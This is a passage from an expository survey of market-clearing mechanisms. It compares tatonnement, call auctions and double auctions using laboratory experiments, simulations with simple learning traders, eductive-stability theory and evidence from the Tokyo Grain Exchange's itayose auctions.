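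Their model follows the economist Alfred Marshall, who described markets in terms of what people would pay for the next unit. Each trader compares the value of one more unit with the latest price and quotes a price in between. Units then go to the people who quote the most. Suppose the last price was 9, one trader values another unit at 12, a second values it at 8, and both quote the halfway point. Their quotes are 10.5 and 8.5, and the price moves to the average, 9.5. The first trader buys a little from the second, so another unit is now worth 11.8 to the first and 8.2 to the second. Their next quotes average 9.75. The price is moving toward 10, although neither trader has calculated how much they would want in total at any price.

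The traders in this model consider only small trades and do not speculate. Asparouhova and colleagues attribute this partly to strategic uncertainty, since working out what everyone else will do in several markets at once is too hard. In their account, people respond by improving their position a little at a time, rather than by the eductive reasoning that is supposed to solve this problem.

Asparouhova and colleagues tested the model in nine sessions of asset trading, each with six to eight periods. The model predicted how prices and holdings moved, and adding Walrasian excess demand did not improve its predictions. This result is compatible with the cycles in Scarf's economy, which occur because a higher apple price makes apple owners richer. The asset markets had no such income effects, since traders' willingness to pay for an asset did not depend on how rich they were. Asparouhova and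 colleagues also accept that when the same conditions repeat, price changes between periods follow the tatonnement. Their rival account applies mainly to early periods, before people have enough history to form expectations.

In theory, trading at the wrong price moves the equilibrium, so it is puzzling that the tatonnement rule works in a double auction. Plott, Roy and Tong (2011), in *Marshall and Walras, Disequilibrium Trades and the Dynamics of Equilibration*, offer an explanation for single markets. The equilibrium stays where it was if the buyer who values the good most trades first with the seller whose cost is lowest, and the next pair follows. Suppose four buyers value one unit at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and four sellers have costs of 3, 5, 7 and 9. The market clears at any price between 6 and 7. After the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 3, the clearing price for the remaining six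 people is still between 6 and 7. If the buyer at 10 traded with the seller at 9 instead, the clearing price would drop to between 5 and 6.

Plott and colleagues ran four experiments, each with six buyers and six sellers who could trade one unit per period. They changed the equilibrium price every period so that nobody could learn it. The traders with the most to gain tended to trade first, although nobody knew anyone else's values. To test whether eagerness for money explained this order, the experimenters converted some people's profits into dollars at a rate more than 30 times higher than others'. They concluded that competition explained the order better, because someone with a higher value can afford to outbid the rest. They had not yet examined markets for several goods, and in Scarf's economy trading at the wrong prices leaves people with goods they can't use without the matching ones.

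### Traders that bid at random

Plott and colleagues also considered chance as a simpler explanation of this order. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder had replaced the people in a double auction with computer programs that chose their bids and offers at random. These "zero-intelligence" traders remembered nothing and did not try to make a profit. With no restrictions, they achieved about 78% of the possible gains from trade on average over five markets, and less than half in one of them. When Gode and Sunder barred the programs from trading at a loss, the average rose to about 99%, compared with about 98% for human traders in the same markets.

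Under this rule, a program that values a unit at 10 picks a random bid of up to 10, and one that values it at 6 never bids above 6, so the first usually trades sooner. As the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs leave, the remaining traders can agree only on prices closer to the equilibrium. The trades therefore follow roughly the order that Plott and colleagues observed, and prices narrow toward the equilibrium within each period, even though the programs do not reason, learn or try to profit.

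Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten objected in 1997 that this convergence depends on the shapes of the supply and demand curves. Suppose six buyers each value a unit at 100 and ten sellers each have a cost of 50. Because sellers outnumber buyers, the equilibrium price is 50. Random buyers bid between 0 and 100, and random sellers ask between 50 and 200. When a bid and an offer are compatible, both lie between 50 and 100, and the average price is 75. All six buyers eventually trade, so the traders realize every possible gain, but the price never approaches equilibrium. Human sellers in such a market would undercut one another.

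One reply is that Gode and Sunder's main claim was about the gains from trade, which the example does not contradict. But the example does show that high efficiency is poor evidence that a market has found its equilibrium price. Cliff and Bruten's remedy also required very little intelligence. Their programs raised or lowered a target profit margin according to the latest offers and whether these led to trades. They converged where the random programs failed, even though they did not model what their rivals wanted or thought. Sean Crockett, Stephen Spear and Sunder made a corresponding extension to several goods in 2008. They gave random traders a simple learning rule and showed that the market then reaches an equilibrium in a model economy where trading repeats without end.

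In Scarf's economy, deduction and the tatonnement predict different price movements, and people's prices followed excess demand. Therefore, neither tatonnement-like price movement nor convergence is a sign of eductive reasoning.

People do contribute something that random programs lack. In 2002, Paul Brewer, Maria Huang, Brad Nelson and Plott compared human traders with random programs in markets that replaced each completed trade with a new buyer and seller of the same kind. The traders with the most to gain never ran out, so the order of trading could no longer push prices toward the equilibrium. Prices still converged with human traders but stayed scattered with the programs. The difference may simply be that people ask for a little less after failing to sell, since Cliff and Bruten's programs converged with little more than that rule.

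## One asset market run as a call auction and as a tatonnement

Gode and Sunder's random programs suggest that a market's rules can produce some of the results that economists usually credit to traders' intelligence. Pouget (2007) explored a related idea in *Adaptive Traders and the Design of Financial Markets* by running the same asset market as a call auction and as a tatonnement. Only some of the traders know what the asset is worth. In theory, both procedures have the same equilibrium, whether traders take the price as given or act strategically, so any difference in the results must come from how easily traders find it.

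### An asset worth 3 or 7

The asset is worth 3 or 7 with equal probability. Four buyers and four sellers can each trade one unit. Two of the buyers and two of the sellers are insiders who know the value. To give everyone a reason to trade, Pouget adds 0.5 to the asset's value for buyers and subtracts 0.5 for sellers. If the value is 7, a trade at 7 earns the buyer and the seller 0.5 each. Prices are whole numbers from 1 to 9.

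In the call auction, each buyer names the highest price they will pay and each seller the lowest they will accept. The auction price is the one at which the most units trade. If several prices tie, the auction uses the one with the smallest gap between demand and supply, and any remaining tie is broken at random. If one side is still larger, a lottery decides who trades.

The tatonnement opens at 5, the asset's average value, and traders say whether they want to trade at that price. The price goes up a step if buyers outnumber sellers and down a step if sellers outnumber buyers. Trade takes place when the numbers match. If they still don't match at the tenth announcement, the process stops and a lottery decides who trades.

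In equilibrium, the price equals the asset's value, all eight traders trade and each gains 0.5. In the call auction, the insiders name the true value as their limit. Uninformed buyers accept any price up to 7, and uninformed sellers accept any price of 3 or more. If the asset is worth 3, four buyers and four sellers want to trade at 3, but only the two uninformed buyers would pay 4 or more, so the price is 3. In the tatonnement, if the asset is worth 7, only the two insider buyers want to trade at 5 and 6, and everyone wants to trade once the price reaches 7.

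### What the call auction asks of an uninformed trader

In equilibrium, the uninformed buyer accepts any price up to 7, even though paying 7 for an asset worth 3 would lose 3.5. This is safe because the insiders do best by naming the true value, so the price will reveal it. A buyer who stops at 3 can never lose, but misses every trade when the asset is worth 7. Against equilibrium play by the others, that buyer gains only half as much as one who accepts prices up to 7.

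Pouget calls the insiders' order a dominant strategy, as honest schedules were in Goeree and Lindsay's call market. That would make the first step easy, because insiders could ignore everyone else. The claim is slightly too strong, because honesty is the best reply only if an insider expects enough competition to keep their own order from moving the price, as it does in equilibrium. Suppose the asset is worth 7, one seller accepts any price from 3, the other sellers hold out for 9, and no other buyer will pay more than 1. An insider who bids 7 will pay a random price between 3 and 7 and gain 2.5 on average, but would gain 4.5 by bidding 3.

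The second step has a larger gap. Suppose the insiders do name the true value, which is 3. Both uninformed buyers accept prices up to 7, but both uninformed sellers cautiously hold out for 7. Two units can then trade at 3, with four buyers for two sellers, or at 4, 5 or 6, with two buyers for two sellers. The rules set the price at one of the higher values, and the uninformed buyers lose 1.5 on average. Across both possible values of the asset, a buyer in this situation loses 0.5 on average with the bold order and gains 0.125 with the cautious one.

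Uninformed traders therefore have to predict each other's orders as well as the insiders'. Even if everyone knows that the insiders are honest, iterated elimination does not determine what the uninformed traders should do. A cautious buyer may believe that the other uninformed buyer is bold and that the uninformed sellers are cautious, and a cautious seller may believe that the other uninformed seller is bold and that the uninformed buyers are cautious. Each belief makes caution the best reply, so caution is rationalizable. The bold order is rationalizable too, since it is a best reply in equilibrium, so Pouget's remark that it is strictly dominated must be a slip.

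### What the tatonnement shows before anyone commits

An uninformed buyer in the tatonnement sees the price before answering. Buying at 3 can't lose money. Buying at 7 gains 0.5 if the asset is worth 7 and loses 3.5 if it is worth 3, so the buyer must be at least seven-eighths sure that it is worth 7 to break even on average.

The path of the price can provide that certainty. Suppose the insiders answer honestly. If the asset is worth 3, then at a price of 5 both insider sellers want to sell, and at most the two uninformed buyers want to buy. Buyers can't outnumber sellers, so the price can't rise. A rise above 5 therefore means the asset is worth 7, whatever the other uninformed traders are doing. For similar reasons, an uninformed buyer should refuse to buy at 5. If the asset is worth 7, the two insider buyers and this buyer make at least three buyers, against at most two sellers, so the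 market can clear at 5 with this buyer's order only if the asset is worth 3.

Insiders do not have a dominant strategy here either. An insider buyer who faces one eager seller and no competing buyers at a price of 5 may do better to wait for a price of 4. Honest reporting becomes a dominant strategy only at the tenth announcement, when the price can no longer change.

| | Call auction | Tatonnement |
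|---|---|---|
| Is honesty dominant for insiders? | No, since a lower bid can lower the price | Only at the tenth announcement |
| Is the equilibrium order dominant for uninformed traders? | No | No |
| What makes that order safe? | Insiders are honest and other uninformed traders are not too cautious | Insiders are honest |

In the tatonnement, the trader therefore still has to understand why the price moved, but no longer has to imagine every price that might result and what each would mean. Pouget adds that the decision itself is simpler, since the trader answers yes or no to one price at a time.

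### Two ways of learning from results

Pouget then simulated traders who learn from experience, using a model that Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho published in 1999. Each simulated trader keeps a score for every possible order and chooses an order with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score, so it chooses orders with higher scores more often. All scores start equal. Insiders keep separate scores for the two values of the asset.

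Pouget compared two ways of updating the scores. In reinforcement learning, a trader adds each round's profit or loss only to the score of the order just used. In belief-based learning, the trader also credits every unused order with what it would have earned, which amounts to expecting other traders to behave as they have so far. Neither kind of learner thinks about other traders' motives.

Each combination of market and learning rule ran for 1,000 trials of 200 rounds. The table shows the average total gain of the four uninformed traders, which is 2 in equilibrium.

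| Market and learning rule | Round 20 | Round 100 | Round 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call auction, reinforcement | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Call auction, belief-based | 1.24 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tatonnement, reinforcement | 0.44 | 1.69 | 1.97 |
| Tatonnement, belief-based | 0.96 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

Only the call auction with reinforcement learning failed to reach equilibrium. By round 200, its insiders gained 1.53 out of 2, and the market as a whole achieved 44% of the possible gains. Uninformed traders chose the cautious order just over 25% of the time and the equilibrium order only 13% of the time. If the insiders were always honest and the uninformed traders always cautious, the insiders would gain 1.5 and the uninformed traders 0.5. The simulated uninformed traders gained less than 0.5.

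The failure begins in the early rounds, when insiders are still trying orders at random and the price carries little information about the value. Suppose an uninformed buyer tries the bold order in the first round and pays 5 for an asset worth 3. The loss of 1.5 cuts the chance of choosing that order again from 11% to about 3%, if the other scores stay the same. Three later gains of 0.5 would offset the loss, but the buyer now tries the order only about once in 37 rounds. When the insiders eventually start to reveal the value, the bold order has become profitable, but the buyer rarely uses it and so has little chance to learn this. A belief-based learner doesn't have this problem, because the score of the bold order rises even when the buyer does not use it.

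Two further simulations support this explanation. In the first, uninformed traders began with a 72% chance of choosing the equilibrium order, but the probability fell because the insiders were still learning. In the second, everyone except one uninformed buyer played the equilibrium from the start. After about 40 rounds, that buyer was choosing equally good orders, with limits of 7, 8 or 9, about 90% of the time. Traders can therefore learn the order, but strategic uncertainty drives them away from it. Pouget found similar results with three possible asset values, more extreme values, random gains from trade and different learning parameters.

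In the tatonnement, a buyer who loses money at 5 becomes less likely to buy at 5 but no less likely to buy at 7, because each price has its own score. A limit order in the call auction combines the decisions at different prices into one, so a bad result at one price also makes the buyer less likely to buy at the others. Pouget suggests that stop orders, which take effect only beyond a chosen price, could separate these decisions. But an uninformed buyer who wanted to buy one unit at 3 or 7 and at no other price would need to combine four orders, which would make the auction much more complicated.

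### How people traded

*Financial Market Design and Traders' Bounded Rationality* (Pouget, 2007) had earlier compared the two procedures with human traders in a similar market. The thesis containing this experiment, *Bounded rationality and financial markets*, reports that prices reflected the asset's value almost perfectly under both. Trading was cheaper in the tatonnement, however. Traders in the call auction did not discover the equilibrium strategies, and they achieved a smaller share of the possible gains from trade than those in the tatonnement.

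Prices could be accurate even if the uninformed traders did little reasoning. If the insiders are honest and all the uninformed traders are cautious, the call price is still exactly 3 or 7, but only two units trade instead of four. Someone who looked only at prices would wrongly conclude that the market had reached equilibrium.

Pouget suggests that people in experimental markets learn mainly by reinforcement, since simulated reinforcement learners also did well only in the tatonnement. But in the call auction, the simulated learners produced inaccurate prices, whereas the human traders' prices were nearly perfect. One likely reason is that human insiders can see at once that paying 7 for an asset worth 3 is a bad idea, while simulated insiders had to learn this by trial and error. The human uninformed traders may also have been cautious because they reasoned about one another and doubted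 that the others would be bold. The experiment's aggregate results can't separate these explanations.

Other experiments suggest that reasoning about a price before seeing it is hard. In *No-Trade in the Laboratory*, Angrisani and Guarino gave people clues about an asset's value and asked each to name a buying price and a selling price. When trade could not benefit both sides, theory predicted that nobody would trade, because another trader's willingness to deal is bad news. People did not reach this equilibrium by reasoning alone, but they moved toward it over time as they saw market results. *Learning from unrealized versus realized*, which compares simultaneous with sequential trading, also finds that outcomes are worse when people fail to think through hypothetical prices.

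Traders also respond less to their own influence on the price than theory predicts. In *Price Formation in Single Call Markets*, Friedman and Cason (1997) gave traders new random values and costs in every period. The traders' orders matched several general predictions of equilibrium theory, but changes in the pricing rule affected them less than the theory predicted.

Biais, Bisière and Pouget (2009), in *Equilibrium Discovery and Preopening Mechanisms in an Experimental Market*, found that traders tend to place manipulative orders before a call auction when those orders are not binding, so showing traders provisional prices beforehand may not be an easy remedy.

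### A market without insiders

The tatonnement may have less of an advantage when nobody has inside information. In *Trading Institutions in Experimental Asset Markets*, Guler, Lugovskyy and colleagues (2024) compared it with a call auction and a double auction in an asset market known for producing bubbles. They ran five markets under each procedure, with 132 participants in all.

The asset paid a random dividend in each of 15 periods, averaging 24 francs, and was worthless afterwards. The traders could therefore work out its fundamental value, which fell steadily from 360 francs in the first period to 24 in the last, but they did not know how much the others would pay. Unlike Pouget's traders, they could trade several units at a time.

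The tatonnement in each period opened at the median of the traders' price forecasts, and its step size usually shrank as it went on. In one early period it opened at 320, where buyers wanted 39 units and nobody wanted to sell. With a step size of 2, the price rose by 78, to 398. At that price, sellers offered 45 units and nobody wanted to buy, so with a step size of 1 the price fell by 45. At the eleventh announcement, buyers and sellers both wanted to trade 12 units.

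| Median market | Double auction | Call auction | Tatonnement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between price and fundamental value | 82% | 35% | 28% |
| Share of all units traded per period | 27% | 8% | 11% |

Bubbles were significantly larger in the double auction than in the call auction or the tatonnement, which did not differ significantly from each other. Guler and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of prices in each period. In their model, some traders value the asset at its latest price plus a small upward bias. In a double auction, these traders update their valuations after each trade, so the bias builds up many times within a period. In the other two formats, a single price per period limits this buildup.

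The comparison with Pouget suggests that the value of trial prices depends on what traders need to learn from them. Pouget's uninformed traders had to infer from the price whether the asset was worth 3 or 7, and a trial price gave them information before they committed. In this experiment, traders had nothing to learn about the dividends from the price, so trial prices offered little that a call auction did not. The evidence comes from a small number of markets. The tatonnement sessions also took place in New Zealand and the others in Indiana, although earlier experiments had found similar behaviour at the two universities.

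Guler and colleagues also gave each trader a short test of whether they stop to check an intuitive but wrong answer. People who scored well earned about 11% more than the others in the double auction, but earnings did not differ significantly under the other two procedures. The test does not measure how well people predict their rivals, but the result suggests that a single price per period protects less careful traders.

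### Prices between one call and the next

The price in a call auction can adjust if the auction runs repeatedly. In *Call Market Experiments*, Plott and Pogorelskiy (2017) held two calls in each trading period, over seven sessions with 123 participants. Traders knew their own values or costs, could trade several units and could see everyone's orders. They could change or withdraw their orders until the call, while the screen showed the provisional price. Prices approached the competitive equilibrium over successive periods, and did so again after the experimenters raised every value and cost partway through.

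Plott and Pogorelskiy asked what determined the change in price from one call to the next. The tatonnement rule uses only excess demand, but a price that follows Newton's method also takes its slope into account:

price change = excess demand ÷ fall in excess demand when the price rises by 1

In the first section's market, for example, excess demand is 60 at a price of 4 and falls by 10 for each rise of 1 in the price. Newton's method therefore raises the price by 6 and reaches the equilibrium of 10 in one step, whereas the tatonnement with a step size of 0.05 had only reached 7 after its first step. Goeree and Lindsay's computer used a similar method to find prices from traders' schedules.

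Prices in the repeated call auctions followed Newton's method more closely than the tatonnement rule, even though no computer was doing this calculation. The order book contained the information the method needs. Shortly before a call, the number of new bids compared with new offers to sell indicates excess demand. After the call, the unfilled orders just above and below the price indicate how fast demand and supply change with price.

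Plott and Pogorelskiy found the same pattern when they simulated the market with zero-intelligence programs, so traders did not need to understand the process to produce it. They attribute the pattern to the auction rules and the shapes of demand and supply, not to strategic behaviour. They chose values and costs that suited a study of convergence, and they leave it to others to test markets where traders have a stronger incentive to withhold units.

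### Reasoning about what a price reveals

In Pouget's call auction, uninformed traders have to work out what a price would mean before they see it. Guesnerie and others have studied when this is possible in principle. *Eductively Stable Transmission of Information through Prices* (Desgranges and Guesnerie, 2004) reviews a model by Desgranges in which each of infinitely many traders receives a private, imprecise signal of an asset's value and submits a schedule of how much they would buy or sell at each price. The supply of the asset varies at random, so the price reveals only part of what the traders know collectively.

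The equilibrium in this model is eductively stable only if the price is less informative about the asset than a trader's own signal. When traders expect the price to be informative, they rely on it and give less weight to their own signals. The information in the price then depends on how other traders interpret it, which depends on how they think everyone else interprets it. When private signals are more informative than the price, traders mostly follow their signals, so others can predict their behaviour. The same condition is also necessary in Maik Heinemann's version with a finite number of traders.

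*Strongly Rational Expectations Equilibria, Endogenous Acquisition of Information and the Grossman-Stiglitz Paradox* (Desgranges and Heinemann, 2008) adds the decision of how much information to buy. Firms are unsure about a cost that affects them all, and each can buy a private signal of it. The price also signals this cost, but random changes in demand make it less precise. The more information the other firms buy, the more the price reveals, and the less any one firm needs to buy. If each extra unit of precision costs the same, reasoning about rivals leads firms to the equilibrium only when the price is less than half as precise as a private signal.

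They illustrate this with numerical examples. In the first, no firm would buy more than 0.9 units of precision, the best amount if the price revealed nothing. If every firm bought 0.9, the price would reveal so much that the best amount would be 0.31. If every firm bought 0.31, the best amount would be 0.83. Further rounds narrow the range toward the equilibrium of 0.62, much as the wheat farmers' reasoning converged to a price of 40. The other examples make demand steadier, so that the price reveals more.

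| Precision with which demand is known | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information each firm buys in equilibrium | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Information in the equilibrium price | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Amounts that reasoning cannot rule out | 0.62 only | 0.20 to 0.86 | 0 to 0.90 |

In the last case, firms that expect the others to buy 0.9 will buy nothing, and firms that expect the others to buy nothing will buy 0.9. Reasoning about each other therefore does not narrow down how much they will buy, as in the onion market. If the firms were given these amounts of information instead of choosing them, all three equilibria would be stable, because in each the price is less precise than the private signal.

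### Why Pouget's traders face a different problem

Desgranges and Guesnerie also report a case where traders can deduce a fully revealing price. Such a price is always eductively stable when the asset has two possible values, some traders know which is correct, and the supply does not vary at random. The insiders' orders then differ so clearly between the two values that nobody can mistake one for the other. Pouget's model has these features, and its equilibrium price is fully revealing.

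Random supply changes this. With bell-shaped variation in supply, the equilibrium is stable if

share informed × share uninformed × (difference in an insider's demand)² ≤ 4 × variance of supply.

The difference is how much more an insider would buy when the asset has its high value than when it has its low value. A market where half the traders are informed, like Pouget's, is the hardest case for stability because the product of the informed and uninformed shares is then largest. Small random variation in supply of this kind therefore makes the equilibrium unstable, though it is stable when supply doesn't vary. Desgranges and Guesnerie explain that the type of variation matters. If supply varies only within narrow fixed limits, the price can still fully reveal the value, and the equilibrium remains stable.

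The insiders must also have what Guesnerie calls sharp information. In a counterexample, three equal groups each see a signal, R or V. If two groups see V and one sees R, nobody can be certain how many groups saw each signal. Traders then cannot deduce the equilibrium, even with no randomness in supply. Pouget's insiders meet the condition because they know whether the asset is worth 3 or 7.

The theory therefore predicts a better outcome for Pouget's market than he observed in the call auction. One reason is that traders in the theory submit a schedule, which can specify a different quantity at each price. An uninformed trader could offer to buy at 3 and at 7 but not in between, which removes the risk of paying 5 for an asset worth 3. A single limit order does not allow this. The theory also assumes so many traders that no single order affects the price, whereas two uninformed buyers can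 push up the price in Pouget's call auction.

Pouget's traders can each buy or sell only one unit, however confident they are, which also rules out the main source of instability in the theory. In the theory, uninformed traders who trust the price too much place large orders, which distort the price for everyone else. In the model with two asset values, the equilibrium can't be stable if uninformed traders are in the majority and buy more when the price rises. Pouget's traders have difficulty in the call auction because they are too cautious, having not yet seen that they can trust the price.

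Uninformed traders who observe prices over many periods learn the asset's value faster when insiders' demand responds strongly to that value and supply varies little. Desgranges and Guesnerie point out that the same conditions make the equilibrium harder to deduce in advance. This is a reason to let traders see trial prices before they commit, since they can learn from prices even when the equilibrium is hard to deduce.

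## Non-binding pledges on the Tokyo Grain Exchange

Pouget's tatonnement helped uninformed traders because they could answer a trial price without committing themselves. The same freedom lets traders give false answers to move the price. Pouget's traders dealt in single units, which limits this manipulation, but traders in real markets often want many units. The Tokyo Grain Exchange sold futures contracts by tatonnement, and economists have used its records to look for false answers from professional traders.

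### How the auctions ran

The exchange used a method called itayose, in which an auctioneer conducted a tatonnement for one futures contract at a time. Traders responded to each provisional price by pledging to buy or sell set quantities. They could change their pledges freely until total buy and sell quantities matched, at which point every pledge became a trade.

The procedure differed from textbook tatonnement in two ways. First, the auctioneer had some freedom in choosing how far to move the price and when to end the auction. Second, as Eaves and Valero (2009) explain in *Differences in opinions and the volatility‐volume relationship on the Tokyo Grain Exchange*, all of a commodity's contracts were auctioned in sequence with only seconds between auctions, so traders could learn from the price in one auction before pledging in the next.

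The exchange still preferred this method in 2009, when it announced in *Present Continuous Trading System To Be Discontinued* that its soybean and coffee contracts would move from continuous trading to call trading. It reversed this policy in January 2011, replacing its trading sessions with a continuous platform. In *Tokyo Grain Exchange President Yoshiaki Watanabe's New Year Message*, Watanabe hoped the platform would bring more trade to a stagnating market. *Notice of Market Consolidation* then scheduled the transfer of all the exchange's contracts to two other exchanges for 12 February 2013. The word itayose survives on Japanese derivatives markets, but it now refers to a rule for matching orders in opening and closing auctions.

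### Why a large buyer would hold back

In *Strategic Trading in a Two-Sided Foreign Exchange Auction*, Goldberg and Tenorio (1997) explain the temptation with a market that has one large buyer and many small sellers. Suppose that at price p the buyer truly wants 12 − p units and the sellers together offer p units. The buyer values x units at 12x − x²/2. The table shows what happens if the buyer pledges the same number of units the sellers offer, which ends the auction at that price.

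| Price | Sellers offer | Buyer truly wants | Buyer's gain | Gain of buyer and sellers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 22.5 | 27 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 22.5 | 35 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 36 |

An honest buyer lets the price reach 6 and gains 18. A buyer who pledges only 4 units at a price of 4 gains 24, but the sellers' gain falls from 18 to 8 and the total gain falls from 36 to 32. The buyer gains nothing by going slightly beyond 4 units, because an extra unit is worth about 8 but costs 4 and adds about 1 to the price of each of the other four.

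This strategy takes no skill in timing. If the buyer pledges 4 units at every price, sellers offer fewer than 4 units when the price is below 4 and more than 4 when it is above, so the price moves to 4 from any starting point as long as the auctioneer's steps are not too large. Large sellers, like the grain sellers in the first section, gain by offering less. If both sides hold back equally, the price can stay near 6 while the number of units traded falls.

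### What changes with many traders

In 1961 William Vickrey pointed out this temptation to hold back. Leonid Hurwicz added in 1972 that a trader with any noticeable share of the market gains by misstating even when everyone else is honest. But the gain may be tiny. Suppose the market consists of several copies of the buyer and sellers above, and everyone except one buyer pledges honestly.

| Number of buyers, with sellers in proportion | Dishonest buyer's best purchase (honest: 6) | Final price | Gain from dishonesty |
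|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5.45 | 5.94 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 5.71 | 5.98 | 0.045 |

With ten buyers, the dishonest one gains only 0.045 more than the 18 he would gain by being honest. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976) proved a general version of this result in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*. Honest demand is usually not a best reply, but the most one person can gain by departing from it goes to zero as the economy grows by replication. The same holds for other kinds of growth if the economy's prices meet a further condition.

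These calculations assume that the other traders are honest, but dishonest pledges can also be stable. Suppose there are equal numbers of buyers and sellers, and each seller truly wants to sell p units at price p. Every buyer pledges 5 units at any price up to 5 and nothing above it, and every seller pledges 5 units at any price of 5 or more and nothing below it. The market clears at 5, although buyers truly want 7 units each at that price. A buyer who asks for less pushes the price below 5, where the sellers pledge nothing, and a buyer who asks for more pushes it above 5, where the other buyers pledge nothing. No trader gains by changing only their own pledges, even with a thousand buyers and a thousand sellers.

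This is part of a wider problem. Hurwicz showed in 1979 that, with two traders and two goods, the equilibria of such a game include outcomes far from the competitive one. William Thomson found, also in 1979, that replicating the traders does not shrink this set of outcomes. Otani and Sicilian (1990), in *Limit properties of equilibrium allocations of Walrasian strategic games*, find a large set of equilibria whenever the number of traders is finite. A large market therefore gives each trader little reason to be dishonest if the others are honest, but it does not guarantee that traders will be honest.

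Cole and Tao (2015) show in *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency* that, in auctions of gross substitutes with many copies of each item, the worst loss from strategic behaviour vanishes as the market grows if the number of copies is somewhat uncertain. The pledges in the last example depend on everyone knowing exactly where the market will clear, so a random change in supply would disrupt them. Small markets need not lose much either, since even a lone buyer in the table's example destroyed only a ninth of the total gain. *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* (2013) gives efficiency guarantees that do not require a large market.

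### Holding back in the laboratory

The tatonnement performed very well in early experiments. Joyce (1984), in *The Walrasian Tâtonnement Mechanism and Information*, ran auctions in which each trader could trade a single unit and values stayed the same across auctions. Prices converged, and traders achieved more than 97% of the possible gains on average. Joyce also compared auctions where buyers and sellers were together, and could see how many people on the other side wanted to trade, with auctions where they were apart and could not. According to Goldberg and Tenorio, the two sides held back equally when together, but buyers held back more than sellers, and gained more, when apart.

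Traders with only one unit each have more reason to be honest, because they can hold back only by staying out of the market. Bronfman, McCabe and colleagues (1996), in *An Experimental Examination of the Walrasian Tatonnement Mechanism*, therefore gave each person several units and changed everyone's values and costs in every period. Prices were still competitive, but buyers and sellers both understated how much they wanted to trade, and every version of the tatonnement was less efficient than a continuous double auction.

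Bronfman and colleagues tested some versions that showed traders the flow of pledges and some that had an "improvement rule", under which a trader who stayed out at one price could lose the right to pledge at the next. When each person has one unit, such a rule can make honesty a dominant strategy, because a trader who holds back for a better price can't then trade at it. With several units, they explain, a trader can hold back some and stay in the market with the rest. Only the version that showed all the pledges and had no improvement rule came close to the double auction, so the rule meant to discourage holding back did not help here.

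These experiments do not show whether people held back to exploit others or to protect themselves from others doing the same. Joyce (1998), in *Demand Revelation and Tatonnement Auctions*, removed the second motive by having people trade against a computer that always stated its full demand or supply. People still systematically held back. They were in the same position as the large buyer above, and their behavior is the clearest laboratory evidence that people understand how to move the price.

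Traders lose more by holding back when an auction can fail. In *The impact of brokers on the dynamics of a Walrasian auction* (2012), five buyers and five sellers could each trade up to five units. If everyone had pledged honestly, 25 units would have changed hands at a price between 51 and 52. The participants did not know the step size, and an auction ended without trade if it had not balanced after twelve prices.

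Only 7 of 24 auctions cleared. Near the deadline, prices often swung between highs at which all the sellers pledged everything and lows at which all the buyers did. In the auctions that cleared, the average price was 51.1, almost exactly the competitive price, but the traders exchanged only about 15 units and achieved 63% of the possible gains. People who would have profited from trading held back about two of their five units.

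Other groups included two brokers, who saw three other people's pledges, added their own and passed on the total. These groups cleared 29 of 48 auctions, partly because the brokers often pledged the number of units that would balance the pledges they had seen. The proportion of such orders rose from 19% to 39% when the experimenters paid brokers 20 cents for each unit traded. But traders still held back almost as much when the market cleared, and efficiency rose only to 67%.

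*Seller Beware* (Winn, Parente and Porter, 2016) later found the same behavior in a related format, two-sided auctions in which the price moved steadily up or down. Buyers held back more when the price was rising, while sellers behaved much the same whether it rose or fell.

### Dollars in Moscow, beans in Tokyo

Goldberg and Tenorio looked for the same behaviour in a real tatonnement, the Moscow Interbank Currency Exchange, where banks traded dollars and rubles. Each session opened at the previous session's exchange rate, and the auctioneer moved the rate in fixed steps until bids and offers matched. Because they could not observe what a dollar was worth to each bank, Goldberg and Tenorio examined how opening bids and offers from January 1992 to August 1993 changed as more banks joined. They reasoned that new competitors should make the existing banks hold back less.

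When the number of banks passed 52, demand changed as the theory predicts, which suggests large buyers had lost some of their power over the price. An earlier increase, past 41 banks, appeared to have the opposite effect, but it coincided with new import taxes that may have driven out some buyers. On the supply side, new banks did not seem to weaken the existing sellers, who probably represented Russia's main exporters of raw materials. The evidence is indirect, and the central bank was also trading, but the results suggest that a few large traders can keep their influence in a tatonnement even as others join.

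The Tokyo evidence is more direct because it includes the pledges that traders made during each auction. In *Walrasian Tâtonnement Auctions on the Tokyo Grain Exchange*, Eaves and Williams (2007) studied 15,677 auctions of corn and redbean futures from 1997 and 1998. Few pledges were deceptive, and both the pledges and the provisional prices were informative. Prices formed in much the same way as in continuous double auctions.

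Eaves, Melvin and Mohapatra (2008), in *Excess demand and price formation during a Walrasian auction*, then tested whether excess demand moved these prices as Walras described. When excess demand was larger, the price eventually changed more and adjusted faster. Excess demand explained much of the variation in the size of the price change, but little of the variation in speed. One possible explanation is that a human auctioneer chose the price steps. Both relationships weakened later in a sequence of auctions, when earlier prices had spread information more evenly among the traders. Traders were therefore learning from one another's pledges, which requires some reasoning about what other people know.

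Eaves, Williams and Power (2016), in *Do traders strategically time their pledges during real-world Walrasian auctions?*, followed individual traders through 9,604 redbean auctions. Experiments had led them to expect that some traders would at first hold back or even make contrarian pledges, such as offering to sell when they wanted to buy. They found no contrarian pledging, and as many traders overstated what they wanted as understated it. Most pledged seriously from the start. Pledging styles varied a lot between traders, but the differences had no apparent relationship to profits or to whether the auction reached equilibrium.

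These findings are strong evidence against bluffs that traders reverse before an auction ends. They are weaker evidence against steady under-revelation, because the exchange's records show pledges and trades but not what each contract was worth to the trader. The large buyer who pledges 4 units at every price never changes a pledge and buys exactly the amount pledged, so in the records that buyer would look just like an honest trader who wanted 4 units. An experimenter can tell the two apart because the experimenter chose the buyer's values.

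### Why Tokyo's traders rarely bluffed

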